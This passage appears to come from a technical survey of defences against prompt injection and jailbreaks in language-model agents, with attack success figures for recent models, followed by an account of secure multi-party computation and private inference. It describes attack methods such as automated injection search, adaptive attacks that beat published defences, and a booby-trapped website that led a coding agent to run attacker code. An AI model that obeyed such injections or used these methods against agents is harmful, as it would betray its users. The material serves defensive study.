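GCG is too slow to run on every training example. A typical attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. Adversarial training in embedding space avoids this search. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by small amounts. The trainer uses PGD to alter the embeddings, keeping each one within a fixed distance of its original value, and trains the model to behave correctly on the altered embeddings.

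This restores a perturbation set, but it differs from the set of inputs a real attacker can use. Most points near an embedding match no token, so the training covers inputs that nobody can type, while a rewritten sentence with the same meaning may lie far outside the set. Xhonneux and colleagues showed in 2024 that this training still made models more resistant to jailbreaks made of real tokens, and that it took much less computation than searching for those jailbreaks during training. Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the network's hidden states, the numbers that its middle layers compute.

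Circuit Breakers, a 2024 defence against jailbreaks, also works on hidden states. It trains the model to replace the hidden states that normally lead to a harmful answer with unrelated ones, while keeping those for harmless requests about the same.

Russinovich's defence changes a model's hidden states without retraining it. It estimates a direction in them associated with obeying injected text, then subtracts it from the hidden state of every token that a tool returns. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, this reduced attack success rates on five models from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. Parameter manipulation was much harder to stop. A search over 24 wordings still succeeded in 13 of 18 cases.

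### An automated attacker as trainer

Shi and colleagues describe how Google used automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5:

1. They wrote varied conversations in which an agent uses tools and handles invented private information.
2. Automated attackers searched for injections that made the agent leak that information, and another program turned the successes into thousands more.
3. For each successful attack, they generated a response that ignored the injection and completed the user's task, and trained the model on it.

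They also used reinforcement learning, then ran new attacks on the trained model and compared the results with those for Gemini 2.0. Two of the attacks, TAP and Actor Critic, produce natural-language text, while Beam Search adds odd strings of tokens. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
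| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Training nearly eliminated successful attacks that used odd strings but did much less against those in fluent language, and TAP still almost always succeeded with the unfamiliar tool. Testing with old attacks would have hidden these weaknesses, because injections built against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on its successor.

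Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability from this training, whereas image classifiers trained to be robust lose a lot of accuracy. One reason may be that the model only has to learn to ignore certain instructions, rather than become insensitive to small changes anywhere in its input. They also found that better models can be easier to attack, because they follow instructions more reliably, including the attacker's.

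Other developers use similar loops. In December 2025, OpenAI described training a language model by reinforcement learning to act as an attacker and find prompt injections. These injections are then used to train its browser agent. Anthropic exposes its models to injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards them for not complying.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested StruQ, Meta SecAlign (a later version of SecAlign), Circuit Breakers and nine other defences in October 2025. Its researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They used four families of attack, each of which repeatedly proposes texts, scores the results and uses the best ones to produce more:

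- **Gradient attacks** estimate which token changes would help.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks, with a reward for success.
- **Search** has a language model rewrite the most successful texts over many generations.
- **Human attackers** entered an online competition with over 500 participants.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they expected to work best. These are some of the results.

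| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on hidden states | 100% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

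On a fixed list of attacks, the attack success rate was 2% against Meta SecAlign and as low as 1% against the two prompting defences. The MELON attacker knew how the defence worked, but the search still succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge. The tests differed between defences, so the percentages don't show which one is best.

People were the strongest attackers. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, they succeeded in every case, compared with 69% for search. The result for people counts a case as a success if any one of hundreds of participants succeeded, but a public agent may face many more attackers.

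*The Attacker Moves Second* distinguishes training on attacks prepared in advance from optimising new attacks inside the training loop. Training on a fixed collection teaches the model to recognise that collection, whereas the adversarial training that works for images attacks the current weights at every step. StruQ and SecAlign take their injections from a few templates, so they use the weaker approach of training on prepared attacks. Google's method falls in between, because it generates strong attacks automatically but then trains on a stored set of them.

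### Better results in 2026

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, first tried adding successful attacks from a learned attacker to the usual training templates. The attacker kept repeating two formulas that worked. After training on these, the model's failure rate against an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

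The paper's method, RETA, rewards the attacker for using varied strategies. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection, and a program measures how much of that strategy can be expressed as a combination of known ones. The smaller that share, the larger the attacker's bonus.

The defender then trains on the successful attacks with reinforcement learning. It earns rewards for not carrying out the injected task, for completing the user's task, and for checking before each action whether it follows from the user's request. That request is a more stable basis for deciding whether to act than the wording of the data, because an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change what the user asked for.

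He et al. tested RETA on two small models with six adaptive attacks. On one of them, Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 32.1% without a defence, 12.5% with Meta SecAlign and 2.9% with RETA. The most successful attack succeeded against RETA in 7.5% of cases. On clean tasks, RETA's completion rate was 60.8%, compared with 61.9% for the undefended model.

When RETA failed, the model sometimes correctly identified an instruction as untrusted but followed it anyway. It also sometimes rejected harmless data it needed for the user's task. RETA's extra security came with a lower task completion rate during attacks, 55.8% compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign.

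SecAlign also did well in Russinovich's tests. A search over 24 wordings for parameter manipulation succeeded in all 18 cases against the undefended model, but in only one against a version trained with SecAlign. No defence that left the model's weights unchanged did nearly as well. However, SecAlign's training data contained the same families of wording as the search, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. An attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds had a 47% success rate in the banking tasks.

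Much of the disagreement between these results probably comes from how hard the attackers tried.

| Test | Defence | Attacker | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues | SecAlign | White-box, up to 25 added tokens | – | 57% to 75% |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Meta SecAlign | Search with a large computing budget | – | 96% |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5, calendar tool | TAP, 2,160 queries | 100% | 94.6% |
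| He and colleagues | Meta SecAlign | Six black-box attacks, 40 cases | 32.1% | 12.5% |
| He and colleagues | RETA | Six black-box attacks, 40 cases | 32.1% | 2.9% |
| Russinovich | SecAlign | 24 wordings per case | 100% | 6% |

For Shi and colleagues, the figure without a defence is Gemini 2.0's.

The undefended column shows how strong the attacks are. He and colleagues chose cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable, yet their attacks succeeded against that model less than a third of the time on average. On the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded only 14.2% of the time. Because these attacks usually fail even without a defence, they are a weak test of a good one.

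The sample is also small. The 7.5% is three cases out of 40, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 20%. RETA also trains on attacks built against the original, undefended model, so by the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second* it still uses a fixed collection, though a much more varied one. It does seem to improve on Meta SecAlign under the same attacks. It is not known how RETA would do against hundreds of human attackers, or against a white-box attack like the ones in *Claudini* that beat Meta SecAlign every time.

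### Attack rates on current agents

The attack success rates that developers publish depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for that model, which was released in late 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because nearly every attempt fails in some scenarios, while a few attempts are enough in others. The success rate for one attempt therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for 100.

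The success of an attack also depends on the kind of task. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that no attacks succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the rate by the 200th attempt to 57.1%.

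Newer models are much better at resisting hostile instructions. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

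Some of this protection comes from outside the model. When Anthropic tested its models without safeguards, the attack success rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.7% for Opus 5, both with extended reasoning. The rate was 29.7% for the larger Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, the best result. Yet on the Gray Swan test, Mythos 5 had done better than Opus 4.8, at 2.6%. Results on one test therefore don't reliably predict results on another. *Adaptive Adversaries* found the same problem with individual scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar averages, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4.

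OpenAI and Google publish less. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figure for injections in outside content, which means about one attack in 35 succeeded, but it doesn't give the number of attempts. VentureBeat's mid-2026 comparison found no injection results in Google's model card for Gemini 3. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, claims that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. This suggests that the model is hard to attack, but PromptArmor is promoting its own benchmark and isn't a neutral source.

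Large public tests keep finding weaknesses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a competition in which attackers had to hijack an agent and hide this from the user. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, all of which failed at least once.

A measured rate of zero can also be misleading. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed a targeted attack that worked 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. Rehberger set up a website so that the agent, by taking sensible steps towards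 the user's goal, ended up running the attacker's code without ever being told to do anything harmful.

If the 720 runs had been a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would have put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the calculation doesn't cover an attack like Rehberger's, which he chose because it was unlike the usual ones.

### Higher costs and limited powers

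Shi and colleagues accept that training won't make a model immune, but argue that it is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to spend more and use methods that are easier to detect. Without a defence, a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to make. They also recommend several layers of defence. A warning placed after the untrusted data, telling the model not to reveal private information, reduced TAP's success rate with the calendar tool to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust.

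How much adversarial training helps depends on the attacker. Suppose it cuts the success rate of attacks from 50% to 2%. An attacker who must get into one particular company then needs about 50 attempts on average instead of two, which gives the company many more chances to notice. But if an attacker sends the same email to a million agents, about 20,000 of the attacks still succeed, and sending the emails costs almost nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore concentrate on attacks that work in many settings at once.

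Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, agrees that training seems to make attacks much harder. But Willison still advises against using agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage, even after a test in which 6,000 attempts failed. This seems right for agents that control payments or delete files, because one successful attack may be enough to cause such damage.

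The alternative is to limit what an agent can do, whatever it reads. An agent that can read email but has no tool for sending anything can't forward private messages, however convincing the injection, though the injection could still change how the agent writes its summary. This guarantee is like a certificate, but it covers a stated set of actions instead of inputs, so it doesn't require a perturbation set for text.

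Removing tools makes an agent much less useful. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, is meant to let the agent keep its tools by separating planning from reading untrusted data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan of which tools to use. Another model reads the untrusted data but can't call tools. The system tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a security policy before every action. An injected sentence can therefore change the content of a summary but can't add a new step to the plan.

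Some tasks don't fit this design well. If the user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, nobody can write the full plan before reading the email. The RETA paper doesn't compare RETA with CaMeL because He and colleagues think current benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison. In some tasks a fixed plan makes the injection irrelevant, and in others it keeps the agent from getting information it needs.

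A fixed plan doesn't stop the false bill either, because the plan was to pay the bill. Russinovich recommends controls on where the details of an action come from. For example, the bank's software could let the agent pay only accounts that the user has already saved. This would stop a payment to a stranger even if the model treated the bill as genuine, but it wouldn't stop the agent from paying a false amount to a saved account.

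## What secure multi-party computation hides and guarantees

Secure multi-party computation lets parties compute an answer that depends on everyone's private data without trusting anyone to collect it. It limits what the parties can read, whereas taking tools away from an agent limits what the agent can do with the data it reads. Two drone operators, for example, might want to know whether their planned routes cross without revealing the routes. In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used secure computation to calculate pay statistics from 114 companies that wouldn't hand over their raw data.

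Andrew Yao posed the problem for two parties in 1982. Lindell's *Secure Multiparty Computation* credits Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson with extending it to many parties around 1987. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Wigderson showed that the parties don't need unproven assumptions about hard mathematical problems, provided that every pair has a private channel and fewer than a third of the parties cheat. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, by Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, describes the field as a "theoretical curiosity" in the 1980s that has since become a tool for building real systems.

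### Computing on shares

Most protocols begin by splitting each secret into shares that look random. For example, the owner of the number 42 can share it among three parties using arithmetic modulo 101, where 101 counts as 0, 102 counts as 1, and so on. The owner picks two shares at random, say 17 and 60, and chooses the third so that all three add up to 42. The third share is 66, because 17 + 60 + 66 = 143, and 143 − 101 = 42.

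Two parties who pool their shares still learn nothing about the secret. If they hold 17 and 60, a missing share of 66 would make the secret 42, a missing share of 67 would make it 43, and so on through all 101 possibilities. These are equally likely, so more computing power wouldn't help the parties find the secret.

The parties can add shared numbers without exchanging any messages. Suppose three parties hold 17, 60 and 66 as shares of 42, and 50, 20 and 61 as shares of 30, where each set of shares adds up to the secret modulo 101. Each party adds its own two shares, which gives 67, 80 and 26. These add up to 173, which is 72 modulo 101, the sum of 42 and 30. The parties can also multiply a secret by a public number without exchanging messages, because each party just multiplies its own share by that number.

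With this kind of sharing, nobody can recover the secret if one party disappears. Shamir's scheme avoids this problem by making the secret the value of a line at zero. The owner of 42 might pick the line 42 + 10z and give the parties its values at z = 1, 2 and 3, which are 52, 62 and 72. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share is consistent with every possible secret. Curves of higher degree raise the number of shares needed.

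### Multiplying with a precomputed triple

Multiplying two secrets is harder, because the product of two sums contains terms that mix different parties' shares. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in the early 1990s, uses a multiplication triple. The triple consists of shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. The parties prepare it before the inputs arrive, and nobody knows a, b or c.

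Suppose the parties hold shares of x = 5 and y = 7, and of the triple (3, 4, 12):

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y.
2. The parties publish the results, which reveals that x − a = 2 and y − b = 3.
3. Each party adds its share of c, twice its share of b and three times its share of a. One party also adds 2 × 3 = 6.

The new shares add up to 12 + 8 + 9 + 6 = 35. This works because xy = (a + 2)(b + 3) = ab + 2b + 3a + 6. Nobody has seen the 35, and the parties can use their shares of it in the next step.

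The published values 2 and 3 reveal nothing about the secrets 5 and 7, because a and b are random. But each triple is safe to use only once. If the parties used a = 3 again to hide a secret of 9, they would publish 6, and anyone could subtract the earlier 2 to learn that the new secret is 4 larger than the old one.

*SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025) explains that many protocols have two phases. In the offline phase, the parties generate triples and other random material, which is slow but doesn't require the inputs. In the online phase, they compute the answer. A published running time may cover only the online phase.

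### Garbled circuits

Yao's method for two parties, called a garbled circuit, works on single bits. The parties write the function as a circuit of logic gates such as AND. One party, the generator, picks two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each of the four possible input combinations of a two-input gate, the generator encrypts the correct output label so that only someone with those two input labels can decrypt it. The generator then shuffles the four encrypted labels.

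The other party, the evaluator, receives one label for each input wire. The labels on a gate's input wires decrypt exactly one of the gate's entries, which gives the label for its output. The evaluator repeats this through the circuit. The labels look random, so the evaluator can't tell which bits they represent. At the end, the generator explains only the final labels.

The evaluator also needs labels for its own input bits, but can't reveal those bits to the generator. They therefore use oblivious transfer, in which the generator offers both labels for each bit and the evaluator receives the one it needs without the generator learning which one.

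Yao's garbled circuits need few rounds of messages but send a lot of data. De Viti and colleagues' implementation turns every bit into a 128-bit label. When they compared 1,024 pairs of numbers, garbled circuits were the fastest protocol in their class but sent far more data than the one that sent the least.

### Running a neural network

A neural network's linear layers only multiply and add, which suits arithmetic on secret-shared values. The parties can use a triple of matrices to compute a layer's entire matrix product in one round of messages.

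A ReLU is more difficult because its output depends on whether a number is negative, and no party can tell that from its own share. In the modulo 101 example, the numbers 51 to 100 could represent −50 to −1. The shares 17, 60 and 66 then represent 42, but changing the last share to 76 makes the total 52, which represents −49. To find the sign, the parties in effect have to add their shares bit by bit, including the carries, while keeping every bit hidden.

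*A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) describes SecureML, a 2017 system that uses arithmetic on secret shares for the linear steps and garbled circuits for the activation functions between them. SecureML replaces the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, with three straight pieces, because exponentials are hard to compute on shares. It stores fractions as scaled whole numbers, so every multiplication produces extra digits. Each server cuts the extra digits off its own share, which almost always gives the right answer to within one unit in the last place.

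Newer systems often use function secret sharing for comparisons. A dealer splits the comparison function into two keys, and each party evaluates its own key with little communication. But the keys are large, and each works only once.

On ordinary hardware, matrix multiplication takes up most of a language model's running time. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) explains that when a model runs under cryptographic protection, steps such as activation functions take up most of it instead. Designers therefore often replace these steps with simpler formulas. Only 7 of the 62 private inference systems in the review ran the original model exactly.

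### The ideal functionality

Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with an ideal functionality, the trusted outsider who computes the agreed result. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) define a machine learning protocol as secure if, for every attacker in the real world, there is a simulator in the ideal world such that nobody can tell the two worlds apart.

The simulator is given only the corrupt parties' inputs and outputs. If it can produce a convincing copy of every message the attacker sees, those messages can't have revealed anything beyond those inputs and outputs. In the sharing example, two corrupt parties see the random numbers 17 and 60. A simulator that was never given the 42 could produce equally convincing numbers by picking two at random.

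The comparison also includes the honest parties' outputs, so the definition covers correctness as well as privacy. The trusted party always computes the right function, so an attacker who made an honest party accept a false result would make the two worlds visibly different.

### Who may cheat, and how many

Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but try to learn extra information, while malicious parties may also send false shares or stop responding. Anyone who hacks a server can make it behave maliciously, so a semi-honest guarantee is weak protection against hackers. Even so, 55 of the 62 systems in Das and colleagues' review assume semi-honest parties, and only 4 defend against malicious ones. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) shows that assuming semi-honest parties is unsafe for training, and others have shown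 that a malicious client can steal the weights of a model served under a semi-honest protocol.

Protocols also assume a limit on how many parties are corrupt. Honest-majority protocols require more than half the parties to be honest, so with three parties they can tolerate one corrupt party. Dishonest-majority protocols usually protect an honest party even when all the others collude, but they tend to need more communication. Two-party protocols always belong to this second group, because one corrupt party is already half.

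Many protocols respond to cheating by aborting, which means that they stop without giving an answer. *FALCON* (Wagh, Tople and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-server system of this kind for neural networks. If at most one server is malicious, the system either finishes correctly or aborts. It does not protect against a server that refuses to cooperate, which could block the computation indefinitely. Some protocols identify at least one cheating party when they abort, so that the others can exclude it.

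Guaranteed output delivery is a stronger property, which ensures that the honest parties always get their answer. De Viti and colleagues point out that it is impossible in general without an honest majority. The difference could matter a great deal for a vehicle, because a vehicle whose protocol can abort needs a safe way to continue without the answer.

### Lies, leaks and bad functions

A secure protocol doesn't ensure that the inputs are true. One drone operator could enter a false route, and even a trustworthy third party running the computation instead would accept it. The parties can require signed inputs and check the signatures inside the protocol, which takes more computation, but a valid signature on a photograph proves only which camera took it.

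The result may also reveal a secret. If two companies securely compute their combined sales, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With more companies, the total reveals less about each one. In machine learning, someone who can query a trained model may be able to infer facts about its training data. Wagh and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their guarantee.

Finally, the parties may have chosen a bad function to compute. Chaudhari and colleagues note that protocols "faithfully compute" the agreed training procedure even when some of the training data is poisoned.

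### Catching a cheat with authenticated shares

In the basic scheme, a malicious party can add 1 to its share of the secret 42, and everyone will reconstruct 43 without noticing. Authenticated shares prevent this by attaching a tag αx to every secret x. The parties hold shares of each tag and of the random key α, which nobody knows.

Suppose α is 20. The tag for 42 is 20 × 42 = 840, which is 32 modulo 101. If the cheat changes the secret to 43, the correct tag becomes 20 × 43 = 860, which is 52 modulo 101. The cheat would have to raise its share of the tag by exactly 20, but it doesn't know α and can only guess.

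To check the value 43, each party takes its share of the tag and subtracts 43 times its share of α. The parties commit to their results before publishing them, so the cheat can't adjust its result after seeing the others'. If the opening were honest, the results would add up to 0. Here they add up to 32 − 52 = −20, so the parties abort. With a modulus of 101, a guess succeeds about once in a hundred attempts, but real protocols use much larger moduli.

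Many protocols work modulo a power of two, such as 2⁶⁴, because processors do arithmetic that way, but this weakens the check. A cheat who adds 2⁶³ to a secret must also add 2⁶³ × α to the tag to pass the check. Modulo 2⁶⁴, that product is 0 whenever α is even, so the cheat succeeds half the time without changing the tag. Adding extra bits to every number fixes this, because each extra bit halves the cheat's chance of success.

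The tags remain valid after addition, because αx + αy = α(x + y). Multiplication needs another check, because if the parties used the false triple (3, 4, 13), the product would come out as 36 with a valid tag. They therefore sacrifice some of their triples to test the rest.

Garbled circuits need a different safeguard, since a malicious generator could build a circuit for the wrong function. In a method called cut-and-choose, the generator makes many circuits, and the evaluator opens a random selection to inspect them. The generator has to make around 40 circuits, instead of one, to reduce the chance of undetected cheating to about one in a trillion. Parties that run the same function many times can use fewer circuits per run.

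Authenticated shares at least double the number of values the parties store, and checking the triples adds more work. The total overhead depends heavily on how many parties may be corrupt. De Viti and colleagues tested malicious security with an honest majority by multiplying two lists of 65,536 numbers entry by entry and adding the results. For protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority, they used lists of only 1,024. Malicious security isn't always slower, though. On a slow connection, a three-party protocol with malicious security compared numbers faster than a semi-honest garbled circuit because it sent less data.

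### The cost of private inference

Private inference means running a trained model without revealing the user's input, and often without revealing the model's weights. Secure computation is one of several ways to do this. Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted data without exchanging messages while it runs, but it takes far more computation. Secure hardware runs the model in an isolated part of a chip, so its protection depends on the chip's design and manufacturer instead of a cryptographic protocol.

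In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) compared methods on the same graphics processors. The two parties in their secure computations are semi-honest and don't collude. ResNet-20 is a small network for CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-50 is a larger one for ImageNet, and BERT-Base is a 2018 language model with 110 million weights, run here on 128 tokens. Both connections in the table carry 1 GB per second and differ only in round-trip time. Huang and colleagues estimated the network delays from the number and size of the messages.

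| Model | Method for comparisons | Online time, 0.02 ms round trip | Online time, 70 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Function secret sharing | 0.024 s | 6.9 s |
| ResNet-20 | Binary shares | 0.058 s | 14 s |
| ResNet-50 | Function secret sharing | 1.0 s | 16 s |
| ResNet-50 | Binary shares | 2.2 s | 37 s |
| BERT-Base | Function secret sharing | 2.3 s | 34 s |
| BERT-Base | Binary shares | 8.2 s | 186 s |

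Most of the extra time over the long connection is spent waiting. For ResNet-20 with function secret sharing, 6.9 seconds corresponds to about 100 round trips. Homomorphic encryption avoids the waiting and took 1.7 seconds for the same network on either connection. But it scales badly to larger networks, with estimated times of 164 seconds for ResNet-50 and 149 seconds for BERT-Base.

The amount of data also matters. When Huang and colleagues reduced the bandwidth to 70 MB per second, ResNet-50 with binary shares took 55 seconds instead of 37, which implies more than a gigabyte of traffic for one image. Function secret sharing sends less data online but needs its keys in advance. In one of their tests, the keys for 25,600 ResNet-20 images took up about 3.8 TB, or roughly 150 MB per image.

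Large language models are much slower. Das and colleagues collected these results for models with 7 to 13 billion weights, all with semi-honest parties. A model must repeat this computation for every token it writes.

| System | Parties | Time per token | Traffic per token | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two and a dealer | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB | Graphics processors, online phase only |
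| PUMA | Three | 164 s | 2.1 GB | Local network at 20 Gbit/s, all costs |
| BumbleBee | Two | 832 s | 5.6 GB | Ordinary processors, all costs |

A 100-token reply would take about four and a half hours at PUMA's speed. SIGMA looks much faster, but it needs 255 to 419 GB of keys for each run. The table can't be used to rank the systems, because they make different assumptions and their figures include different overheads. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems in their review.

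A model with 70 billion weights is estimated to take nearly 2 minutes per token with SIGMA, 27 minutes with PUMA and more than 2 hours with BumbleBee, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. The largest model run under full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, while leading unprotected models have passed a trillion.

Progress since then has been useful but modest. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a semi-honest two-server system that processed 128 tokens with BERT-Large in 3.0 seconds online, compared with 4.0 seconds for SIGMA on the same hardware. It also needed less traffic than SIGMA (2.4 GB instead of 2.8 GB) and smaller keys (37 GB instead of 49 GB).

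### Can it run inside a control loop?

A vehicle that processes 30 camera frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each, and a controller for a robot's joints may need an answer every millisecond. At 24 milliseconds, ResNet-20 would just fit the camera's limit, but it only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes and would use about 4.5 GB of keys every second.

Even this result depends on the two servers being almost next to each other. Huang and colleagues consider such figures optimistic, because servers in the same place, perhaps with the same owner, are hard to see as independent. If the servers are far apart, a single 70-millisecond round trip takes more than twice the time available for a frame. ResNet-20 takes 6.9 seconds over that connection, during which a car moving at 15 metres per second would travel about 100 metres.

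Faster processors can't fix this delay, because it comes mainly from distance. Handling 128 images at once makes much better use of each round trip. With binary shares on a fast long-distance connection, ResNet-50 processed 29 times as many images per second this way. Batching doesn't help a car decide whether to brake, though, because the car can't wait for 128 frames.

Computation alone can also take too long. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured secure computation on ordinary processors without network delay. The quickest two-party test of a small neural network took 72 milliseconds, and larger tests took seconds.

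Designers can reduce the overhead of secure computation by using it for only part of the model. In *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (2026), each party runs a transformer on its own data, and the parties use secure computation only for a small part at the end. Traffic for the largest model was just 19 MB. The secure part still took about 60% of the running time with round trips of 1 millisecond and about 95% with round trips of 40 milliseconds, because even small messages take time to cross the network.

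Secure computation is currently too slow for control loops that must respond in milliseconds, except perhaps for very small models on neighbouring machines. Defending against malicious parties would usually make it even slower. Secure computation is much better suited to decisions that can wait for seconds or minutes, such as checking whether two drones' routes cross before either takes off.

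## Hostile inputs to a securely computed model

Secure computation doesn't stop adversarial attacks that alter a model's input, because its definition of security doesn't rule them out. Some surveys nonetheless credit it with stopping adversarial attacks. Liao and colleagues, for example, set out to examine how well secure machine learning libraries do at "fortifying ML systems against adversarial attacks".

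### Why the protocol returns the error

A secure protocol allows only what a trusted party would allow, and the trusted party accepts any input, including an adversarial example. The model gives a wrong answer on that input, so the protocol returns that answer.

The first premise obliges the protocol to compute the agreed function correctly on whatever input it gets. An attacker acting as a client can therefore send an altered image and still follow every step of the protocol. An input can be hostile even when all the parties to the computation are honest, for example if someone else has put a sticker on a stop sign.

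The second premise follows from how cryptographers define the trusted party. In Liao and colleagues' definition, this party stores whatever each client sends without checking it.

Suppose two servers run the three-input classifier on shares of the altered input (0.1, 0.6, 0.1), scaled up to (1, 6, 1) so that every number is whole. With arithmetic modulo 101, one server might hold (40, 90, 73) and the other (62, 17, 29). Each applies the weights (2, −1, 3) to its own shares, which gives 7 and 93. These add up to 100, which represents −1, so the answer is "clear road". Both servers see only random-looking numbers, as they would with the original input, so neither can tell that the input was altered. Authenticated shares wouldn't help, because the tags would match the altered numbers.

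The parties can defend against hostile inputs by agreeing on a function that includes a check. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) does this for language models with a jailbreak filter that runs under homomorphic encryption. The protection comes from the filter, which an attacker may also be able to fool. Encryption makes such checks harder. An ordinary service can detect that a customer has sent 300 nearly identical pictures, but a server that computes on encrypted pictures can't, unless the parties build the comparison into the protocol.

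### Attacks without the weights

The best objection is that the attacker still has to find an adversarial example, and secure inference hides the weights that PGD needs to compute gradients. An attacker who would otherwise have white-box access is therefore limited to black-box attacks.

This is a small obstacle if the protocol returns scores. The three-input classifier gives the original input (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) a score of 0.5. Raising one input at a time by 0.1 gives scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing the changes in score by 0.1 gives 2, −1 and 3, which are all the classifier's weights, found with four queries.

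For a CIFAR-10 image, estimating one gradient this way would take 3,073 queries. Practical attacks don't need the whole gradient. SimBA changes the image slightly in one direction, keeps the change if the correct label's score falls, and otherwise tries the opposite direction. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, does something similar with square patches. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) tested both on a small network adapted for encrypted inference. With about 100 queries per image, SimBA succeeded on 78% of CIFAR-10 images and Square Attack on 86%.

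Other attacks need no queries to the target, because adversarial examples often carry over between models. An attacker can train a substitute on similar data and run PGD on that, as Biggio and colleagues did with their PDF detectors. An attacker who can query the target can make a closer substitute by training it on the target's answers, and Xiao's thesis on model extraction describes how attackers use such copies to prepare adversarial attacks. Secure inference doesn't prevent this copying, because the client is supposed to receive the answers.

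Returning only the label makes query attacks harder, because most small changes to an input leave the label unchanged and the attacker learns little from each query. But in 2018 Brendel, Rauber and Bethge showed that an attack can succeed using labels alone. Their attack starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original image, keeping only steps that preserve the wrong label. An attacker can also use binary search to find where the label changes on the line between the two images, and ten queries locate that point to within about a thousandth of the distance between them. Following the boundary to an adversarial example close to the original usually takes many more queries than an attack that uses the model's scores would need.

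Hiding the weights and scores raises the number of queries an attacker needs, but gives little protection against an attacker who has a good substitute model. Hiding the scores also takes extra computation, because the protocol has to compare hidden numbers to find the largest. Xue and colleagues report that all the homomorphic encryption systems they consider return the scores.

### Adding noise to the scores

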